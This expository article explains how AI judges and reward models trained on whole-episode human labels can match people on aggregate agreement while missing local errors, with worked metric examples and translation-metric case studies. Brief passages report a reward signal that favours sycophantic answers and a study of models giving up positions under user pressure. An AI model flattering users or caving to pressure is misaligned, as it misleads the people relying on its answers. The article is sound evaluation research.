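# Judges trained on whole-episode human labels and the local errors they miss

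## What is a judge trained on whole-episode labels?

A judge is an AI model that scores or classifies another model's output. Some judges are reward models, which developers train to output a number representing quality. Others are general-purpose language models that developers prompt to grade output. Many judges learn from human verdicts on whole *episodes*. An episode is a complete answer, a complete conversation, or the full run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by taking actions in software). A *whole-episode label* is a single verdict on an episode that doesn't show where any fault lies. A *step-level label* is a verdict on one part of the episode, such as a line of reasoning, a sentence or a single action. The distinction matters because of *local errors*, which are faults confined to a small part of an otherwise acceptable episode.

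### What developers use judges for

Human grading is slow and expensive, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, and longer work costs more to grade. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work such as reports, slide decks and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also trained a grader to make comparisons as the experts did. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These rates don't show where the grader and the experts disagreed.

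Some outputs need no judge, because a program can check a numerical answer or run a test suite. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used fixed rules of this kind to train a model on reasoning tasks, but acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the model, that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Judges are mostly used for tasks like these.

Developers use these judges for more than evaluation. They also filter data with them. In *DKL* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to language models, a judge rated question–answer pairs from 1 to 10 and the researchers kept only those rated 10, which cut one book's set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. In best-of-N selection, a model produces N answers and the one the judge scores highest is used. A judge can also supply the reward in training. A reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that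 high-scoring responses become more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, established this method for chat assistants. OpenAI now offers customers a version in which one model grades another's outputs during fine-tuning.

### Episodes and the labels people give them

A chat answer is the simplest kind of episode. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe a model answering a question about the three most common gases in the atmosphere. The answer opens with an irrelevant sentence explaining what an atmosphere is, then names nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The third gas should be argon, but everything else in the answer is true.

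In a mathematical solution, the episode is the whole chain of working. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem about Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package, pays $10 for Netflix, and bundles two other services that cost $10 *each*, at a 20% discount. The solution misses the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and gives Tim's savings as $42 instead of $34. This one local error makes the whole episode wrong, as usually happens in mathematics but much less often in prose.

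An agent run is longer and messier. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, describes a run as an instruction followed by a sequence of steps, each pairing a screenshot with the agent's thought and action. The agent's report can also differ from the actual outcome. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

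Whole-episode labels come in a few forms. The human verdicts in *OSReward* are pass or fail. The InstructGPT labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it contained a hallucination (an invented fact). The hallucination label is narrower than a quality score, but it is still a whole-episode label because a "yes" doesn't show which sentence the labeler meant. To produce preference data for training the reward model, each labeler ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs with a winner and a loser.

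### Fitting a judge to the labels

Take pass/fail labels first. The judge reads an episode and outputs a probability $p$ that it is good. The human label $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The cross-entropy loss for that episode is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,r \log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

and training adjusts the judge's internal weights to make the average loss over the dataset small. Confident mistakes cost the most. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained gave Tim's cable solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. With the true label, $r = 0$, the loss on that example is about 6.9, whereas a judge that hedged at 0.5 would incur 0.69. The formula contains one label and one probability. Nothing in it refers to the word "each" or to the line where the price went wrong.

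A judge trained this way on complete solutions is an *outcome reward model*. Each solution gets one label, which in practice often comes from an automatic check of the final answer, though Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that people could supply it too. Many outcome reward models output a probability after every token (a word or fragment of a word), which looks like a step-by-step assessment, but they aren't trained to assess individual steps. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the developer copies the solution's single label onto all of its tokens, so a correct first line in a failed solution gets the target "incorrect".

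Preferences need a different loss, because a labeler who prefers answer A to answer B has not called either one good. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. The judge gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the judge's weights, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$:

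$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result because both values depend only on the difference between the scores. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero and no threshold above which an answer is acceptable. The InstructGPT team had to shift its scores so that answers written by labelers averaged 0. The usual design also takes the score only from the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that developers discard the model's outputs at all earlier tokens, both in training and in use.

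A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. The usual loss is the same cross-entropy, now summed over the $K$ labelled steps, with a label $r_i$ and a predicted probability $p_i$ for each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{step} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,r_i \log p_i + (1-r_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, with each step labeled positive, negative or neutral. They ranked whole solutions by multiplying the step probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores only 0.60.

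### A number, or reasons and then a verdict

The judges described so far are classifiers in the broad sense that they take in text and output a number. A generative judge writes text. In the simplest version of the method in *Generative Verifiers*, the judge answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. In the fuller version, it writes out a check of the solution before answering. The researchers usually sampled 32 checks and averaged the scores. On Tim's cable bill, the generative judge picked out the line about the bundle, worked out that the price should be $16, and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

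The judge did locate errors in this case, but when training labels cover only the verdict, nothing guarantees that the written reasons are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts process supervision, which gives the judge's critique its own training signal, with outcome supervision, which rewards only a correct preference in the hope that sound critiques will follow. However, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping machine-written reasons whenever they ended in the right yes-or-no verdict still left many poor ones, since a random guess is right half the time. They addressed this by showing a reference solution to the model writing the training examples, which made the actual mistake easier to find.

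Graders that are prompted, without training on the task, can also write reasons. A well-known prompt reproduced in the textbook asks the grader to compare two answers, give a brief explanation, and finish with A, B or a tie. Even with an explanation, the verdict still applies to the whole answer.

### Three units that are easy to confuse

"Step-level judge" can mean that people labelled steps, that the developer trained the judge on steps, or that the judge checks steps when in use. Often one of these is true without the others.

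| Judge | What people label | What the judge trains on | What it checks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model (InstructGPT paper) | Whole answers, ranked | Pairs of whole answers | One whole answer |
| Outcome reward model (Lightman and colleagues) | Whole solution, usually by automatic check | Every token, each with a copy of the solution's label | Whole solution |
| Process reward model (Lightman and colleagues) | Each step, up to the first wrong one | Each labelled step | Each step, then multiplied into one score |
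| Error-span judges (Wu and colleagues) | Exact stretches of text | Sentences or parts of sentences | Each sentence or part of one |
| Toxicity scorer (Wu and colleagues) | Whole online texts | Whole online texts | Each new sentence, by the change in score |
| Prompted claim checker (Anthropic) | Nothing, for training | Nothing specific to the task | Each claim, against its source |

The toxicity scorer in the table shows that a judge can give sentence-level scores even if nobody has labeled individual sentences. Wu and colleagues ran an existing classifier of online text on the output up to each sentence and used the change in score as that sentence's reward. Whether such scores are any good has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the "What people label" column.

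*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward method for computer-use agents, scores every step of a run, but then averages the step scores and combines the average with a score for the whole run. Every step receives the same training signal, so the agent learns nothing directly about which step was bad.

### Why whole-episode labels are common, and what they leave out

People most readily cite cost as the reason for using whole-episode labels. The argument is strong in mathematics, where a program can compare final answers for almost nothing but step labels require human readers. In chat products, whole-answer labels are almost free because users supply them by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes using these ratings as a reward signal and admits that they can favour agreeable answers.

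The saving is less clear for long written answers. Wu and colleagues found that both kinds of annotation took a worker about six minutes per question, and they conclude that detailed feedback costs no more. That is true per question, but in six minutes a worker either marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers, so whole-episode labels still cost less per answer.

Outside mathematics, a better reason for labeling whole episodes is that nobody has to agree on what a step is. Everyday text has no obvious division into steps, as *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), this was partly because a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge.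 Wu's annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained one, so the team settled on sentences and parts of sentences as units.

Some qualities can also be judged only from the work as a whole. Missing information has no location in the text, and Wu and colleagues allowed annotators to record it only against the complete answer. Verdicts on individual sentences also can't show that a report is badly organised, and the experts in *GDPval* often weighed structure, style and relevance alongside correctness.

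A whole-episode label doesn't show where the faults are, how many there are, or which of them influenced the person who gave the label. Lightman and colleagues explain that, in their setting, a whole-solution label and a set of step labels carry the same information when a solution is correct, because both show that every step is right. When a solution is wrong, the whole-solution label shows only that there is at least one mistake, while the step labels also show where the first one is.

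This accounting assumes that "correct" means correct in every step. That assumption can fail even when the label comes from checking the final answer, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. It fails far more often when humans judge prose and agent runs. A labeler may reasonably prefer the answer about the atmosphere, despite its false sentence about carbon dioxide, to a vague or rambling rival. That answer then enters the training set as the winner, and the Bradley–Terry loss falls as the judge scores the whole answer higher, including the false sentence.

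## How can a judge agree with people overall and still miss local errors?

A judge that has learned to accept answers like the one about atmospheric gases can still match people on most of a test set. Developers usually check a judge by running it on episodes that people have already labelled and reporting one figure, the *aggregate agreement*, for how closely the two sets of verdicts match. This figure depends mainly on the most common kinds of episode in the test set, and episodes with local errors may be rare.

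### Ninety percent agreement with no local errors found

Suppose people review 1,000 answers. They accept 500, reject 400 for faults throughout, and reject another 100 because each contains one wrong sentence. A judge rejects the 400 answers with faults throughout and accepts the other 600.

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| People reject: faults throughout | 400 | 0 |
| People reject: one wrong sentence | 0 | 100 |
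| People accept | 0 | 500 |

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines it as the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items, which here is 900/1,000, or 90%.

Some of those matches would occur by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, here 0.9. $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if both raters assigned verdicts at random but kept their own rejection rates. People reject 50% of the answers and the judge rejects 40%, so $P_e = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$ and kappa is $(0.9 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.80$. Many developers would be happy with that. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average. That average was 0.801 on its task.

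*Precision* is the share of the judge's rejections that people also reject, and *recall* is the share of people's rejections that the judge catches. With $TP$ for correct rejections, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{400}{400} = 1 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{400}{500} = 0.8$$

*F1* combines precision and recall as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, which is 0.89 here. All of these numbers look good, but recall on the answers with one wrong sentence is 0/100.

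The overall figures count the first two rows of the table together. A second judge could miss 80 of the thoroughly bad answers and 20 of those with one wrong sentence. Its agreement, kappa, precision and recall would be identical to the first judge's, but it would catch 80% of the local errors. Someone with only whole-episode labels couldn't tell the two judges apart.

For judges that output scores, developers often report a *rank correlation*, which compares the order in which people and the judge place the items. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are $n$ items with no ties, Spearman's version is

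$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a judge orders ten answers as people do, except that it misses a wrong sentence in the eighth-best answer and ranks that answer fourth. The correlation is still 0.88. Kendall's tau, a common alternative, is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

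### How common local errors must be before the figure moves

The 90% came from the mix of answers as much as from the judge. Keep the judge and the 500 rejected answers, and change only how many of those rejections are for one wrong sentence:

| Rejected for one wrong sentence | Agreement | Kappa | Recall on all faults | Recall on local errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 500 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
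| 50 of 500 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 of 500 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 250 of 500 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 400 of 500 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Because people always reject half the answers, $P_e$ stays at 0.5 and kappa equals one minus the local share of the faults. At 10 in 500, no reader of the results would suspect anything. At 400 in 500 everybody would. In between, it depends on what the developer compares the figure with. Next to the 71% agreement among the *GDPval* experts, 75% looks fine even though the judge misses half of all the faulty answers. (Test-set mix has a similar effect on benchmarks for agents.)

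The same arithmetic can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. A rival judge might catch all 400 thoroughly bad answers and half of the 100 local errors, but also reject 60 good answers. Its agreement would be 89% and its kappa 0.78, both lower than the scores of the judge that finds no local errors.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice of this kind at Meta, between two judges that look for safety violations. Violations made up 83 of 1,000 test responses. One judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while the other caught only 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and a higher F1, and its kappa, calculated from the same counts, is slightly higher (0.42 against 0.38). A judge that never flagged anything would have higher accuracy than either, at 0.917.

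Their remedy is *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall on the bad responses and recall on the good ones. It doesn't change when violations become rarer, and it favours the first judge, 0.81 to 0.75. It is the right choice for comparing how often different models misbehave, though somebody who has to read every flagged response may care more about false alarms. Balanced accuracy solves only part of the problem with local errors, because it stops the good answers from outweighing the bad ones but still treats all the bad ones as one group. The judge in the 1,000-answer example scores 0.90 on it.

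Kappa can be low when faults are rare, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones has a kappa of 0.85 when half the answers are bad, but about 0.40 when 2% are. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when nearly every item belongs to one class. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases where safety verdicts agreed at a high rate but chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative.

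### JuICE: 85% accuracy, and most of the bad sentences missed

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in long answers. The answers are stories, creative ideas and how-to advice for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One answer uses the smell of jasmine as a sign of peace, although Indonesian readers associate it with spirits and death.

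Two native speakers and two language models each marked the errors in 1,050 answers. Native speakers then reviewed the marked spans, and the researchers kept only those that every reviewer agreed were errors. That left 7,470 error spans in 33,621 sentences. In the sentence-level test, a judge receives the question, the full answer and one target sentence, and reports whether that sentence contains an error.

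| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.852 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.855 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.848 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The last column isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the other three. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of sentences that contain an error, which is about 18.3% in all three rows. A judge that called every sentence clean would therefore be about 81.7% accurate, and the judges beat that by only three or four points. Their accuracies differ by less than one point, but they catch between about a quarter and about half of the sentences with errors. The most accurate judge misses 61% of them.

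*JuICE* tests prompted general-purpose models, so it doesn't directly test judges trained on whole-episode labels. It also directs the models to individual sentences, which ought to make local errors easier to find. The labels are conservative, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors on which the validators couldn't agree. Two of the models that helped find the errors are closely related to judges in the test, which could inflate those judges' recall. In a separate task, judges had to mark the erroneous words themselves, and none found more than 48% of the errors that people had detected.

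People missed many errors too. On their own, the native speakers marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer, while the final dataset has about seven. When validators reviewed the errors the models had marked, they confirmed between 84% and 93% of them, depending on the model, country and language. They may have confirmed some only because the errors were already marked. But if most of the confirmed errors are real, a person giving one verdict on the whole answer would often be unaware of most of the errors in it. A judge could then agree with that person perfectly because both missed the same errors.

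### The right totals from the wrong items

Judges often appear to agree best with people when developers average scores over many items before comparing them. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions and compared several judges with human graders. They measured agreement on individual answers with Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 66, and a program that only searched the answer for the reference text scored 64. The best judges scored in the high 80s. But when the researchers ranked the nine models by average score, the small model's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and the text search's at 0.99, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

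A judge can miss local errors and still agree with people overall because a consistent bias doesn't change how systems rank. A judge that is equally harsh on every system scores them all wrongly but still puts them in the right order. This no longer holds if the systems make different kinds of mistake. For example, if system A gives 30 thoroughly bad answers in 100, while system B gives 10 such answers and 25 with one wrong sentence, people accept 70 of A's answers and 65 of B's. A judge that finds no local errors accepts 70 and 90, which reverses the ranking. Rank correlation over systems is good evidence for choosing between systems that fail in similar ways, but it doesn't reliably show whether the judge is right about any single answer.

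Matching totals can be just as misleading. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked a model judge of computer-use agents on 245 runs. The human judges and the model each passed 29 runs, but only 22 of these were the same runs. They still agreed on 94% of individual runs, because most runs failed and the model caught 209 of the 216 failures. But according to the human judges, about one in four of the runs the model passed had failed, and someone relying on the model would go on to use those runs.

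F1 involves a similar choice. A researcher can pool the errors from all the reports in a test set and compute F1 once, or compute it for each report and average the results. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, averages per-report F1 over 12 reports when it compares judges with human labels. Suppose one report contains 20 errors, of which the judge finds 18, and another contains a single error, which it misses. With no false alarms, pooled F1 is 0.92, but the per-report average is 0.47 because the second report scores zero. The per-report average better reveals when a judge misses a lone error in an otherwise good text. It also varies more, and it needs a rule for reports with no errors, because F1 is undefined (zero divided by zero) when a judge correctly flags nothing.

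### When people disagree with each other

A low agreement figure doesn't always mean the judge is bad. People also disagree with each other, and researchers often treat the agreement between two people as a *human ceiling*, the most they can reasonably expect from a judge.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tests whether models abandon a position under philosophical pressure, such as a user's argument that the model has no stable self and so can't have commitments. GPT-4o judged whether each model held its position or gave way. Two people also labelled 30 of the responses. Their kappa with each other was 0.395, and their kappas with the judge were 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that the main problem is unclear labels near the boundary between holding firm and partly giving way.

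That is plausible, but 30 items provide only weak evidence. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.73 for the human–human figure. On the full set of 152 responses, the judge's kappa with people was 0.514.

Calling human–human agreement a "ceiling" is also misleading, because a judge can exceed it. Suppose two people each label 85% of a balanced set correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49), but a perfect judge would agree with either of them 85% of the time (a kappa of 0.70). So a judge that only matches the human–human figure may still make many mistakes, and the figure doesn't show whether those mistakes are scattered at random, as the people's are here, or all fall on local errors.

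Sometimes the labels are fine and the judge's instructions are at fault. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to inspect solutions to maths problems in eleven languages. The model agreed with native speakers almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. On whether the solver had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped it, kappa was 0.093, barely better than chance. A second set of native speakers relabelled the same solutions, and where both sets of people gave definite labels, they agreed with a kappa of 0.659. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions the people had received, word for word, its kappa with the second set rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 solutions where a comparison was possible. Both sets of people saw the same worked example, which may have steered them towards the same narrow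 reading, but without the second set of labels Beesetty could not have told a vague category from a bad prompt.

Finer labels tend to be harder for both judges and people. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, judges agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.8 on whether an answer was right, but only 0.38 to 0.52 on what type of response it was. The human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.31 to 0.41 on error types, mostly because the guidelines left room for interpretation.

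### Judges that agree with one another

It is unsafe to collect fewer human labels and rely on agreement among several judges as a sign of quality, because the judges can share blind spots. If five judges all overlook the same wrong sentence, they agree perfectly about that answer despite the error.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on material in eight languages, using two benchmarks built by Indian communities. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a checkable answer.

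If the problem is an ambiguous rubric, rewriting the ambiguous parts should help. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three companies. An editor model split each rubric into separate criteria, the judges applied them to a development set, and the editor rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random. The process used no human labels until the final evaluation.

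On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters. The control edits produced almost none of this gain. Agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). So the rewriting did resolve ambiguity, but apparently not by settling on the experts' reading. Han and Kim point out that the editor had no information about which reading of a criterion the experts had in mind.

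The gain in consensus appeared on only one of three datasets. On medical conversations and on chat about supplied facts, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the preset criteria. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests. The interval for SummEval is also consistent with a small improvement, and the study didn't examine local errors separately. The study still weakens the case for using agreement among judges as the target when repairing a rubric.

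### Figures that would expose a gap

The most useful addition is recall for each type of error. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of models compressed to run with fewer computing resources, compared two judges' labels on 600 outputs. The judges agreed on 71.3% overall, but agreement by category ranged from 90.3% for outputs with no failure to 0% for cases where a single early error spreads unnoticed through the reasoning. These figures don't measure recall against human labels, but they show that two judges can agree on most outputs while never agreeing on one kind of local error. In the sentence test of *JuICE*, the six best judges caught 31–65% of plain language mistakes and 10–31% of the sentences that lacked essential cultural context.

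Evaluators should break down results separately by the size and position of the error. Size can mean the number of words affected or the seriousness of the fault, which *JuICE*'s annotators rated high, medium or low. Position is harder to record in agent runs because an error can begin long before it shows. The failures that Hu and colleagues attributed to misperception, bad planning or stopping at the wrong point typically stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. Evaluators should record both where the error began and where it became visible.

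For the 1,000 answers, such a report might look like this. The second reader's figures are invented.

| Reason for rejection | Answers | Judge's recall | Second reader's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults throughout | 400 | 100% | 97% |
| One wrong sentence, serious, near the start | 20 | 0% | 90% |
| One wrong sentence, serious, later on | 30 | 0% | 75% |
| One wrong sentence, minor | 50 | 0% | 40% |

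The last column shows that a second person catches most of the serious errors, so the judge's failure to catch them is real. The minor errors are partly a matter of opinion, and a judge that missed 60% of them would do no worse than the second person.

False alarms should be reported with these figures, since a judge that rejects everything has perfect recall. One small open model in *JuICE*, Qwen3-30B, caught 64% of the bad sentences, more than any of the larger judges, but only about a quarter of the sentences it flagged contained an error. Each row also needs enough cases. If a judge misses 10 out of 10 local errors, its true recall could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it misses 100 out of 100, the limit is about 3%. Somebody has to find and mark the errors in the test set by hand, but the training data can keep its whole-episode labels.

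## Which errors do whole-output judges miss in translations and long texts?

Researchers have compared automatic judges with people for longer in translation than in any other field. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, publishes human ratings of competing systems, and researchers train judges (which they call "metrics") on those ratings. Some raters give each passage a single score and others mark individual errors, so researchers can compare judges trained on each kind of rating.

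### One number per passage, or a list of errors

In *direct assessment*, a rater gives each segment (a sentence or short passage) one score from 0 to 100. This score is a whole-episode label, with the segment as the episode. Most of these raters are not experts, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), a report on two judges from Google Translate.

*Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, or MQM, asks professional translators to mark the words affected by each error and to record its type and severity. The segment's score is generally a weighted sum of the errors, so lower is better:

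$$\text{MQM} = n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}}$$

A translation with one wrong date (major) and two clumsy phrases (minor) scores 7. In a newer method, error span annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and their severities, then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100.

MQM starts from local labels but adds them into one score per segment, so one major error and five minor ones both come to 5. A judge trained on these scores isn't shown where the errors were, although the scores are better informed because a professional had to look for each error.

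### Wrong dates and misspelt names

COMET, a leading translation judge of the early 2020s, reads a source sentence, its translation and a human reference translation, and outputs a score. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, searched for bad translations that COMET rates too highly. They worked with German and English, in both directions. A translation model produced 100 versions of each sentence, and COMET scored every version $h_i$ with each version $h_j$ standing in for the reference. The version with the highest average won:

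$$h^* = \arg\max_{h_i \in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h_j \in S} \text{COMET}(x, h_i, h_j)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence and $S$ is the set of 100 versions. If COMET barely penalises some kind of error, a version with that error can get the highest score.

Several winning translations contained wrong names or numbers. In one, Green leaves a band in 1980 instead of 1970. In another, Algeria's President Tebboune becomes "Tebboene". When BLEU, an older program that counts matching strings of words, picked the winners, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong. The figure was 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on direct assessment and 16.6% with a version trained on MQM scores, which are based on errors marked by professionals. However, the two COMET versions came from different years, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the labels.

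Amrhein and Sennrich then took correct translations, changed one detail at a time and measured how far the score fell. On average, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, changing a person's name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. In German-to-English translations, one wrong digit lowered the score by 0.024, while one wrong letter in a noun lowered it by 0.270, about eleven times as much. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so differences in phrasing can outweigh the penalty for a wrong digit.

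COMET could detect some number errors. In an earlier WMT test, it mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. But the test only required the score to fall by any amount. In practice, candidate translations differ in many ways at once, and one with the wrong year can score higher because it is better worded.

COMET may miss wrong numbers and names because such errors were too rare in its training data. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 artificial examples of these errors to the 640,000 originals, and lowered the human scores on the artificial ones. With the largest reduction, the retrained COMET penalised several kinds of number and name error more than the matching errors in nouns, but it still penalised a substituted digit too little. Adding more artificial data didn't help. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model underneath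 COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which would be hard to undo with later training, but they didn't test this.

The retrained versions' system-level correlation with human judgments stayed within 0.006 of the original's on average. A developer who looked only at that figure would not have seen that the original missed certain errors, or that retraining partly fixed the problem.

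These results are somewhat dated, since they concern one judge from 2020–21 and a translation model that was modest even then. Ordinary decoding, which doesn't use COMET to choose a translation, also produced fewer wrong numbers. But the experiment gives a reason to check whether newer judges miss small edits that greatly change the meaning.

### MetricX-25: the same ranking of systems, different verdicts on sentences

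Google's MetricX-25 is a more recent judge built on Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Juraska and colleagues trained one version only on direct assessment scores and another only on MQM scores.

They measured both at two levels. Segment-level accuracy is how often the judge and people agree on which of two translations of the same segment is better, or that the two are tied. System-level accuracy compares how the judge and people rank whole translation systems, after averaging over many segments.

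| Test ratings | Segment level: direct assessment | Segment level: MQM | System level: direct assessment | System level: MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (MQM) | 50.41 | 54.71 | 85.62 | 85.55 |
| English–Spanish (MQM) | 68.51 | 68.80 | 82.13 | 78.56 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 54.48 | 56.36 | 92.62 | 89.94 |
| Average of nine pairs (ESA) | 54.72 | 54.20 | 87.65 | 86.45 |

For English–German, the two versions look equal on system-level figures, although one is 4.3 points better on individual segments. Averaging hid the difference, much as it did for the trivia judges that Thakur and colleagues tested.

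The other rows are mixed. For English–Spanish, MQM and direct assessment score almost the same at the segment level, but direct assessment scores 3.6 points higher at the system level. For Japanese–Chinese, MQM is better on segments and direct assessment on systems. On the nine ESA pairs, direct assessment is slightly better at both levels. That may be partly because ESA and direct assessment share a 0–100 scale, and because direct assessment covers nearly 50 language pairs while MQM covers seven. The team ran each experiment once, with one random seed, so gaps of half a point mean little.

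Part of the 4.3-point English–German gain could come from better detecting what professional translators find awkward, rather than from catching more local errors. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) examined judges on the same English–German data, using the same segment-level measure. A judge given only the translation, with neither the source nor a reference, reached 51.7%, beating the MetricX version trained on direct assessment alone. Such a judge can detect clumsy German, but without the source or a reference it can't detect that 1970 became 1980.

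DiIanni and Deutsch also built artificial judges that each detected one category of error perfectly. The judges' segment-level accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the category was (rank correlation of 0.66) than with how heavily people weighted each error (0.30). Segment-level accuracy is more useful than system-level accuracy for finding missed local errors, but a judge can still score well by catching many small faults and missing a few serious ones.

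Training first on direct assessment and then on a mixture of the two kinds of rating gave the highest segment-level accuracy in all four rows of the table, including 55.66 for English–German. On English–Spanish systems, however, this combination scored 77.92, still well behind direct assessment alone.

### The wrong language, and too many error marks

Whole-output judges can also miss faults that affect an entire text. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) needed reference translations of 3,277 documents. They generated up to 26 candidates for each document and picked the one that ranked best under two judges, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were Indonesian texts that it mistook for Malay. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another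 language, nearly always fluent Russian.

One likely reason is that the judge's input didn't specify which language the user had asked for. Google added the target language to the input only with MetricX-25. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for text in the wrong language, the number of flagged winners fell to zero.

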